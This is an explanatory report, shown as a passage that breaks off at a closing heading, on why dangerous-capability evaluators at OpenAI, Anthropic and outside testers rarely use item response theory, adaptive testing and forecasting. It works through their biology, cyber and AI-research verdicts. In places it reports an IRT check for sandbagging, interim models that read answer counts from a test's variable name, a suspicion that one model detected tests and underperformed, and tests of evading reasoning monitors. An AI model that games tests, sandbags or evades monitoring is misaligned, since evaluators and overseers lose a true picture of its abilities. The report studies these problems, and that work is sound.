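# Why frontier dangerous-capability evaluators rarely use psychometric and predictive methods

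## What are psychometric and predictive methods, and what could they add to tests for dangerous capabilities?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could substantially help cause severe harm, for example by coaching someone through making a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or automating AI research. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models run such tests before release, and government institutes and outside testers run their own. Most evaluators build custom tasks, have experts probe the model, and leave the final judgement to staff.

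Psychometrics is the statistics of human testing. For about a century, psychometricians have studied how to infer what someone can do from a limited set of answers, and how far to trust that inference. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities face a similar problem with AI models. Predictive evaluation, a newer body of work, uses past results to forecast how a model will do on new tasks, or how a future model will do. Dangerous-capability evaluators rarely use either approach.

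### What the tests have to decide

A developer's safety policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. A threshold verdict is a judgement about whether a model has reached one of these thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such policies. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, credits these policies with laying the groundwork for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

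A verdict can change how a company develops and releases a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting saved copies of it, and monitoring all its activity, including its written reasoning.

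Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report published with the model, covers two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, so it keeps classifiers, access controls and protections against theft in place. Anthropic judged that the model has not reached CB-2, which is for models that could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon.

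Much of the evidence for such verdicts consists of results on items. An item is a single question or task, such as a multiple-choice question about virology or a long attempt to break into a practice server. Evaluators want to see the model's best performance, and they use prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get it, a process called elicitation. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which had its safeguards removed, because refusals would have lowered the scores below the model's real ability.

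Some tests try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Anthropic also has experts rate uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those a world-leading expert could offer).

Tests also become saturated, meaning that the best models pass nearly everything and the test no longer separates them. On a test of automated influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic links to one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, partly because the test looked saturated and the campaigns targeted simulated people.

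### From a table of passes to a scale

The results of several models on the same items form a response matrix, a table of which model passed which item. The textbook chapter *Data* treats this table as the common form of all AI evaluation and lists the dimensions of dozens of examples. The matrix for the knowledge test MMLU-Pro covers 48 models and 12,257 questions, while the one for the hacking test CyBench covers only 8 models and 40 tasks. In multi-step tasks, each row represents a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its attempts. Any ability inferred from that row therefore partly reflects the scaffold, which is one way elicitation affects the statistics.

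Here is an invented matrix, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

| | Item 1 (easiest) | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 (hardest) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A and C get the same percentage score, but A's row is what one would expect of a middling model, while C fails the easy items and passes the hard ones. That pattern would suggest cheating or carelessness in a student, and it might suggest sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in an AI model. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a check based on this idea in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They used prompts to make models extremely cautious on only part of a test of harmful requests. A statistic computed from the pattern of answers flagged at least 80% of those runs, at a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary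 models.

Psychometricians explain the pattern in a response matrix by a latent ability, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that they infer from the passes and failures. Item response theory (IRT) is the family of statistical models that puts the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items on one scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the two-parameter version, as does *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026):

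P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here, θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates test-takers whose ability is just below its difficulty from those just above it.

A model with θ = 1 has a 50% chance of passing an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, because the exponent is zero. In this theory, an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker passes half the time. On an easier item with b = 0, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the model's chance is 1/1.22, or 82%. On a harder item with b = 2, exp(1.5) is about 4.48, so the chance is 1/5.48, or 18%. If a were only 0.5, the 82% and 18% would become 62% and 38%. Such an item separates stronger from weaker models poorly, so a pass on it is weak evidence of ability.

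The evaluator has to estimate a, b and θ from the response matrix, which takes many models as well as many items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to 192 models, whereas human datasets often have thousands of test-takers. The scale has no natural unit, so by convention the average θ of the group used for estimation is set to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

How much does this gain over counting passes? An older and simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. In that special case the plain count carries all the information about ability, as Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, prove. Real tests of AI models seem not to be like that. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found discrimination varying roughly tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks, and they could reject the equal-discrimination assumption on all eight. (A three-parameter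 version adds a floor for lucky guesses, about 0.25 on a four-option question. It improved the fit on only one of the eight.)

Discrimination also exposes bad items. If weaker models pass an item more often than stronger ones, the answer key is probably wrong. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that psychometric checks flagged about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as faulty. On the revised test, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth place among eleven to second, and its score rose from 80.9% to 94.6%. Deleting the flagged items could not have raised the score that much, even if the model had failed all of them, so corrected grading presumably contributed.

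### Which items are worth asking

IRT also puts a number on how much an item reveals about a test-taker of a given ability. The item's information is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the chance of a pass. The product P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25 when the chance is even, and shrinks towards zero as a pass becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible. That fits common sense, since an evaluator who already knows the outcome learns nothing by watching it. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that AI evaluation should borrow from human testing, give the same result as a variance of 1/(nI) for n items.

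If the model with θ = 1 takes ten items exactly at its level, each with a = 1.5, each item contributes 2.25 × 0.25, or 0.56, to the information. The ten together contribute 5.6, and the standard error is about 0.42. If it instead takes ten very easy items (b = −2) with the same a, like those that make up a saturated test of any length, it passes each about 99% of the time. Each item then contributes only 0.024, and the standard error is about 2.0. Most models lie between −2 and 2 on this scale, so an error that large leaves the evaluator knowing almost nothing about the model's ability. The evaluator would need some 230 of the easy items to match the precision of the ten at the model's level.

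Evaluators can't match items to a model's level before they know that level, so adaptive testing estimates the level as it goes. It gives the model the item with the most information at the current ability estimate, updates the estimate after each answer, and stops once the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out. Suppose the procedure starts by assuming that the model is probably near the average, θ = 0, and all items have a = 1.5. The model passes an item with difficulty b = 0, and the estimate rises to about 0.49, so the next item has a difficulty near 0.49. The model fails that item, and the estimate drops to about 0.13. The steps shrink as evidence accumulates. The GRE, the American admissions test for graduate schools, has worked on this principle for years.

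Adaptive testing also works on language models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered the full scores of several safety benchmarks from roughly ten adaptively chosen items each, which reduced the testing needed by 97–99%. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark of 4,985 items, Truong and colleagues reached a reliability of 95% with about 31 adaptive items, while random selection had not reached that level after 50. They also tried the adaptive procedure on a bank cut to 1% of its size, about 50 items, and concluded that a varied bank matters as well as a good selection rule.

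These are mostly tests of behaviour, though. On most of the benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, a model passes by refusing a harmful request. The results are good evidence that adaptive testing works on AI models, but weak evidence about how short a test of weapons-relevant skill could be.

### Two kinds of prediction

Once an evaluator has estimated θ, the IRT formula gives the chance of success on any item in the bank that the model was not tested on. Predictive evaluation goes further, in two ways that are easy to confuse.

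Forecasting from task demands predicts how an existing model will perform on a task that nobody has tried. The evaluator estimates the task's difficulty from what it requires, such as the number of reasoning steps or specialised knowledge, and uses that estimate to calculate the model's chance of success. If the analysis put a new task at b = 3, the model from the worked example would have about a 5% chance. ADeLe, a method that rates tasks on a set of demand scales, uses this principle. Truong and colleagues call the approach feasible in restricted domains. On reading tests for American school grades 3–8, for example, difficulty predicted from the text correlates at 0.77 with difficulty measured on pupils. They add that the approach remains untested on multi-step reasoning and interactive tasks. Much of what worries evaluators of dangerous capabilities involves such tasks.

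Trend forecasting makes predictions about models that do not exist yet by extending the past course of some quantity. That quantity must stay comparable from one generation of models to the next, such as the time horizon of the evaluation group METR (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) or the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score per model drawn from many benchmarks). The trend may not continue, however. In a plot by Truong and colleagues, the ability of successive versions of GPT-3.5 on a safety benchmark rises from −0.63 in January 2023 to 0.99 in June, then falls to 0.02 in November. Extending the rise from January to June would have wrongly predicted a further increase. Raw capability is probably more stable than safe behaviour, which a developer can retune with every update, but any extrapolation across a change in how developers train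 their models carries the same risk.

A forecast based on task demands can help evaluators judge whether the current model has crossed a capability threshold, because it can predict performance on tasks that are too dangerous or too slow to run. Trend forecasts can help them estimate when models are likely to cross the next one.

### A stable score, a justified score, and a fixed standard

Reliability is how stable a score is when the test is repeated or uses a different sample of similar items. For example, after Anthropic updated its implementation of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, the score of Claude Opus 5 moved from 0.59 to 0.55 and that of Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard these small shifts as meaningful, but they show that a gap of three or four points is weak evidence of a difference between models.

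Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the use made of a score. A test can give perfectly stable scores and still lack validity. For example, Anthropic has an automated test in which a model designs DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus while evading DNA suppliers' screening. The company intends to drop the test because it now doubts that good scores mean the designs would work biologically. Using more items of the same kind, or choosing them better, would make the scores more precise but would not resolve that doubt.

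Psychometricians disagree about what validity is. In the tradition of Lee Cronbach and Samuel Messick, it is the degree to which accumulated evidence supports an interpretation of test scores. The Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom, whose view Truong and Koyejo adopt, holds that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. His definition is harder to apply to dangerous capabilities, because it is far from obvious that a single attribute, "ability to help make a biological weapon", causes success at virology questions, laboratory planning and DNA design. Zhuang and colleagues, who advocate psychometric methods, say that more research must establish whether psychometric principles fully apply to AI.

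Truong and colleagues go further and leave safety evaluation out of their roadmap because, they argue, the correct response depends on context and values. That is a reason not to treat refusals as an ability, but it applies less to dangerous-capability tasks with a definite outcome, such as writing a working exploit.

A mismatch that matters more for threshold verdicts is that most of the methods above were developed for tests that rank test-takers, which psychometricians call norm-referenced. Zhuang and colleagues explain that an ability of 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the group used to estimate the items. Threshold verdicts are criterion-referenced, like a driving test, which checks each candidate against a fixed standard regardless of how the others perform. The CB-1 verdict depends on whether a model could significantly help a person with basic training, however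 the model ranks against others. Anthropic's cut-offs are also criterion-referenced, at least in form. It counts a score as notable above 0.80 on its long virology tasks, and at or above the human expert average of 0.221 on the Virology Capabilities Test.

IRT can be used to test models against a fixed standard, but someone has to judge where on the θ scale that standard lies, because no formula supplies it. A test for ranking models needs items spread over the whole range of ability, whereas a test against a standard needs them concentrated around the cut-off, where the decision is hard. Routine data cleaning can also remove items that matter for safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all models gave the same result, which is correct when the aim is to tell models apart. But if every model on the market can complete a step in making a pathogen, that result is very informative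 to a regulator even though it doesn't help rank the models.

### What a threshold verdict could gain

If an evaluator has settled on a cut-off and the items are sound, the most immediate gain would be a common scale. When a test saturates or its makers lose confidence in it, evaluators replace it and can no longer compare older models' scores with those of newer ones. IRT can link the old and new tests through shared items, or through AI models that took both. As Truong and colleagues stress, the link holds only if the statistical model fits. It fails if AI models from different families have the same overall ability but different chances of answering an item correctly, and AI models differ from one another in more ways than exam candidates do.

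Verdicts could also come with a numerical estimate of their uncertainty. Anthropic already puts error bars on individual test scores. For verdicts, Anthropic calls it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1, and in 2025 OpenAI treated a version of GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence. Neither statement quantifies the uncertainty. In the worked example, suppose the cut-off is 1.5, the estimate 1.0 and the standard error 0.42. The chance that the model is above the cut-off is then about 12%, and it would take around 28 items of suitable difficulty, instead of ten, to put the cut-off outside a 95% interval. A policy could set a maximum acceptable chance in advance. The estimated chance would account only for random variation in which items the model passed, so poor elicitation or an invalid test could still make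 it badly misleading.

Shorter tests would help most where experts have to grade each item or the model has to work on it for hours. But the savings so far come from large banks of prompts that are quick to run and automatically scored. Anthropic's long-form virology evaluation has only two tasks, too few for an adaptive procedure to select from.

Forecasts may be most useful to a developer whose policy sets requirements for a model before it is finished, as OpenAI's does at the Critical level. Safeguards such as stricter isolation take time to build, so a developer that waits for test results on the finished model will start building them late. The obstacle, according to Truong and colleagues, is that hardly anyone registers forecasts of how future models will perform and then scores them against the results, so there is little evidence yet about which forecasting methods deserve trust.

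## How do evaluators reach a verdict on dangerous capabilities today?

Developers define their capability thresholds in words, and few of the definitions include a number. Staff then have to consider test scores, expert reports and experience from daily use together, and decide whether a model meets the definition.

### The wording of the thresholds

In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to write working zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that a system's makers don't yet know about, for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. (A hardened system has extra layers of defence, as current browsers do.) The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

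OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classifies a model's biology capability as High if the model can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. The capability is Critical if the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering cycle with no human involved.

Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 draw much the same line in biology, between known and novel weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the danger from novel weapons as coming from moderately resourced groups, perhaps with expert backing, whose weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's second tier is for models that can run operations completely autonomously, develop new means of attack and adapt to persist. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes that wording from the company's November 2026 system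 card.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is partly numerical. A model reaches it if the model can fully automate the company's AI research and development, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of its progress.

Words such as "many" and "meaningfully" leave much to judgement. OpenAI reduces this by setting cut-off scores on particular tests, which it calls indicative thresholds. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also separates the tests OpenAI uses to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results count towards a verdict.

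### Biology: three passes out of four

OpenAI's biology verdict on GPT-6 Astra shows how the cut-offs work. The company assumes that one of a novice's main obstacles is lacking laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge that people learn at the bench rather than from papers. It therefore gave the model four sets of questions, mostly about experiments that had gone wrong.

| Test | Questions | Experts compared | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
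|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, partly with images | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Not stated | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On the tacit knowledge test, it is the score someone would get by giving the experts' most common answer to every question.

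The last column is an upper bound, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some hazardous questions and counts each refusal as correct to avoid underrating the models. This lifts Astra's score above the threshold on the tacit knowledge test. Its score corresponds to 38 right answers out of 60, with another 16 questions refused or only partly answered, and the threshold corresponds to 48. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, excludes refused questions, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. The choice of method therefore matters little here, unless the model happened to refuse the questions it would have got wrong.

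Astra scored above the thresholds on three of the four tests. OpenAI says two of those three, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may have become saturated, and it treats the model as High as a precaution. (A test can saturate well below 100% if some of its answers are wrong or disputed.) Of the other two tests, Astra scored above the threshold on one and below it on the other. OpenAI adds that laboratory uplift studies might still change its conclusion.

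One of those two results is also much stronger than the other. OpenAI gives the scores in its text without margins of error, but treating each question as an independent trial gives rough ones. On the virology test, the standard error is just under 3 percentage points and Astra is about 25 points above the threshold, so chance can't explain the pass. On ProtocolQA, the standard error is nearly 5 points and the refusal-adjusted score is less than 9 points below the threshold. That threshold is an estimate from 19 scientists, and another 19 might have set it several points higher or lower. The one failure is therefore the least certain of the four results, which gives OpenAI's caution some statistical support that the company didn't claim.

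For the Critical level, OpenAI tests whether a model can predict the results of real laboratory experiments, and no longer compares its scores with human scores. For example, the model predicts how well variants of a viral shell will package DNA, or how single changes to a human protein affect its function. On the packaging task, it sees 5,000 measured examples and predicts 1,100 others. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the measurements, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. A freely available protein model scored 0.288, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 0.600. On the protein task, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. It also missed the thresholds on the other two tasks, so OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach the Critical level.

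OpenAI based the cut-offs for the three newest tasks on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts (and, for one task, also on a baseline calculated from earlier data), and it calls setting a threshold difficult. Scoring 0.60 on a harmless protein is very different from helping an expert design a pathogen, and no published result connects the two. OpenAI has retired two earlier tests of this kind. On one, some interim versions of the model inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test software. On the other, a second AI model did the grading, so a high score might have meant only that the tested model had learned to copy the grader's mistakes.

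Outside results can also conflict, as they did for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's own High-level tests showed a slight decline, the testing firm Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found both improvements and declines. Two leading experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. OpenAI kept the rating at High. Mowshowitz suspects that the model detected the tests and deliberately underperformed, which would make the declining scores misleading, a suspicion that adding up passes and failures cannot test.

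Anthropic relies more on watching experts at work. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it had teams work for up to 16 hours on two research scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which ideas were new. Anthropic decided the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what higher number would have changed the decision.

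These are opinions about uplift, not measurements of it, because nobody did the same task without the model. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also ran two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. In June, Anthropic described its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 as much less clear than earlier ones.

Anthropic can also reach a verdict by comparing a model with one it has already assessed. When it assessed Claude Opus 5 in July, it started from the judgement that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. This assumes that models have a general level of ability and can be ranked by it. A latent-ability model rests on the same assumption, but evaluators can use it to estimate that level and check whether the assumption fits the data.

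### Cybersecurity: two successful attacks

OpenAI reached its cyber verdict on GPT-6 Astra in two steps. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September it said that the model meets the threshold. By then, OpenAI had already begun to strengthen its safeguards on the basis of the first finding, which required much weaker evidence than the second.

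Some of the evidence came from automated benchmarks. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and graders give partial credit for 16 steps on the way to arbitrary code execution, which means running any instructions the attacker chooses. The model earns full credit for a flaw if any one attempt achieves arbitrary code execution. The score therefore measures the model's best performance but gives little information about its reliability.

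Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI doesn't take this score at face value, because on one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in through a different one it remembered from the following year. To avoid such recall, OpenAI built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that became public after the model's training data ends. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved code execution in 31.5% of attempts on OpenAI's internal test of recent browser flaws, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%. The drop from 100% to 31.5% can't be attributed to memory alone, because the first figure is a best-of-five score with partial credit and the second is a success rate per attempt.

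Other benchmarks showed a large jump over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model must work out what 262 compiled programs do without seeing their source code. Given four attempts, Astra fully solved 99.2% of them and Sol 68.7%. On 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses internally, Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one. OpenAI reports no human baseline for any of these tests. This is reasonable because the threshold depends on whether a model can act without people, not whether it outperforms them, but it leaves Sol as the only point of comparison.

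The evidence that most closely matched the threshold's wording came from OpenAI's own security experts. They gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 sub-agents. They could supervise it for safety but not contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a browser's protections, on a version that turned out to lack some of its defences. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

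Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better on such targets in November, when it solved none of the 15 hardest challenges, according to Infobae.

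A model can be Critical for hardened targets even though an outside tester, Irregular, found that it beat none of the fully hardened ones. One reason is that a single clean success proves that a model can do something, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong tools or stopped too soon. OpenAI makes the same point when it calls its results a lower bound. The experts and Irregular may also have meant different things by "hardened", and outsiders can't compare the targets because OpenAI withheld the names and configurations of its own.

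The threshold, however, refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI's experts attacked two. Generalising from two to many is a sampling problem, which requires estimating how likely success is on the next hardened system, given these results and Irregular's failures. OpenAI judged the evidence as a whole and gave no probability. A forecast from task demands could estimate that probability directly, if it worked on attacks of this length.

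Anthropic faced similar evidence with Mythos 5.2 and decided the other way, under a differently worded threshold. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws in a test, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5. With so many items, the margin of error on the Mythos score is only about 1.4 points either way. The model had also nearly saturated ExploitBench. Anthropic still judged that it had not reached the second tier, and Mowshowitz again asks which results would have changed the company's mind. More precision would not have helped, because the rediscovery test has no stated link between a score and the ability to run an operation alone.

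### AI research: a survey of 16 staff

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 posed a serious risk of automating research and development. The model had saturated most of the company's automated tests for this, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could do long software engineering tasks to a high standard but was far from able to automate everything that research requires. It described the model as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a human specialist hours, and as reliable only on a smaller set of generally simpler tasks. From this it concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It also said it hoped to develop new methods as the current ones became saturated.

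There is a case for asking staff, who use the model every day on the work in question and see failures that no benchmark contains. But when METR reviewed the verdict, it found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the survey. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no", and with 16 respondents, one answer is about 6% of the sample.

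METR's more fundamental objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation, when AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaced every researcher, and that might also be dangerous. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The verdict was probably right, but the survey was weak evidence for it. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and more use of evidence that gives early warning.

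OpenAI had newer tests when it assessed GPT-6 Astra, and it relied less on opinion in this area. In the test that OpenAI thinks may give the earliest warning, the model had to find 41 real faults in the company's research experiments. Experienced researchers had taken hours or days to solve these faults. Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78.05%). OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High, but its text doesn't state the threshold. The omission matters because the score has a 95% interval from about 63% to 88%. If the threshold is 80%, one more solved fault would have put Astra above it.

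Four other tests cover parts of AI development, such as speeding up the training of a small language model or improving an existing one within five hours. The best human solution to the small-model task scores 72.38% on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI warns that success on a small training run doesn't show that a model can design and operate a very large one. It judged that Astra had not reached High.

Eleven weeks later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, the first model with that rating it has released to the public. The lighter GPT-6.2 Sol went through the same five types of test and did not reach High. Mowshowitz thinks the tests don't give a good picture alone, but are good enough when combined with experience from internal use.

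Of these cases, Anthropic's November verdict on Mythos 5.2 comes closest to a statistical decision, because the threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress and analysts had estimated the pace. Anthropic said it believed that internal use of Mythos 5.2 did not double its progress. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the analysts refitted their model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. Mowshowitz argues that nobody can confidently rule out a doubling on those figures, and he is right as a reading of the interval. Whether Anthropic has to rule out a doubling, or only think it unlikely, depends on how much confidence the policy requires.

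One day after the release, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so in this one area a forecast decided the verdict. The policy allows this because it covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects.

METR also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model probably could not fully automate AI research at Anthropic. Part of its evidence was Anthropic's own report that the model solved a clear majority of an internal set of tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Mowshowitz says this "verges on anecdata".

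### Outside testers and a government benchmark

Outside testers mostly supply measurements and leave the verdict to the developer. SecureBio ran each of its knowledge tests on GPT-6.2 Astra at least ten times and compared the scores with those of PhD-level experts. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the expert baseline is 21.6%. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model manually.

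SecureBio's most useful finding concerned refusals rather than scores. With OpenAI's separate safety filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Better statistics would not have made the finding more convincing, because the difference between 2% and 100% is clear without a confidence interval.

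The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both companies' models. It examined whether GPT-6 Astra could evade people who monitor its written reasoning. It estimated Astra's time horizon on mathematics problems solved without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute gave a 95% confidence interval for Astra and warned that the model might have seen some of the problems before. Based on this and other tests, it said that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it made no claim about whether monitoring works overall.

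In the United States, the institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The first benchmark from its partnership with Scale AI is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that experts selected the questions, reviewers with PhD-level training checked them, and Scale keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%.

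The published summary also reports that the models' assessments of how dangerous each question was differed considerably from experts' ratings. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially harmful. Scale had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

DualChem is closer to a conventional standardised exam than anything in the three verdicts above. All the models answer the same private questions, and the results would fill a response matrix of about 18,000 cells, compared with 320 for the hacking test CyBench. The top score is 67%, so better models could still score higher, and with 600 questions its margin of error is about 4 points either way. The link to harm is again weak. Scale's research lead says the aim was to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model, but the accuracy of a model's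 answers is only indirect evidence of that. The benchmark also has no cut-off, and Scale's head of policy says it is for the government to analyse the results and make the decisions.

### How far "rarely" holds

The table below covers Anthropic, OpenAI and outside organisations that have tested frontier models. An empty cell means there is no evidence either way on whether the organisation uses the method. "Withheld" means the organisation is known not to have disclosed this information.

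| | Pass rates | Confidence intervals | Expert red-teaming or review | Uplift studies | Latent-ability models | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | On some safety tests | Yes; names of cyber targets withheld | Earlier laboratory studies | Capability index, for GPT-6.2 | |
| Anthropic | Yes | On some test scores | Yes | Two biology trials, for Mythos Preview | Capability index | Expected progress, for the AI research threshold |
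| METR | | | Yes, partly using non-public material | | Time horizon | |
| SecureBio | Yes, from repeated runs | | Yes | | | |
| Irregular | Yes | | | | | |
| UK AISI | Yes | On its mathematics estimate | | | Time horizon, for mathematics | |
| CAISSI and Scale AI | Yes | | Expert ratings of severity | | | |

Evaluators rarely use psychometric and predictive methods in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI did not cite latent ability, estimates of item difficulty or forecasts when it explained its verdicts on GPT-6 Astra in those areas. For biology, it counts how many test scores are above their cut-offs, and for cybersecurity it weighs benchmarks together with expert demonstrations. Anthropic's decision on CB-2 likewise seems to depend on how experts rated the work.

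The word "rarely" is already becoming outdated for AI research. Both companies now report a capability index alongside their research tests, and a trend estimate can address Anthropic's threshold. The argument over a factor of 1.88 came in November, only nine months after Anthropic's February survey.

Anthropic and OpenAI could be using psychometric and predictive methods more than they disclose, either in unpublished analyses or in redacted material such as an appendix of Anthropic's February report. But OpenAI's stated reasons for its biology and cyber verdicts on GPT-6 Astra show no sign of such use.

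## Which evaluators already use these methods, and for what?

The longest-running exception is METR's time horizon, which METR has published since March 2025 to track how quickly AI agents improve at software work and AI research. Anthropic adopted a capability index in April 2026. In August, a paper with two authors from the UK AI Security Institute applied item response theory to tests of safe behaviour. Of these, only Anthropic's index is documented as part of how a developer decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

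### How METR reads off a time horizon

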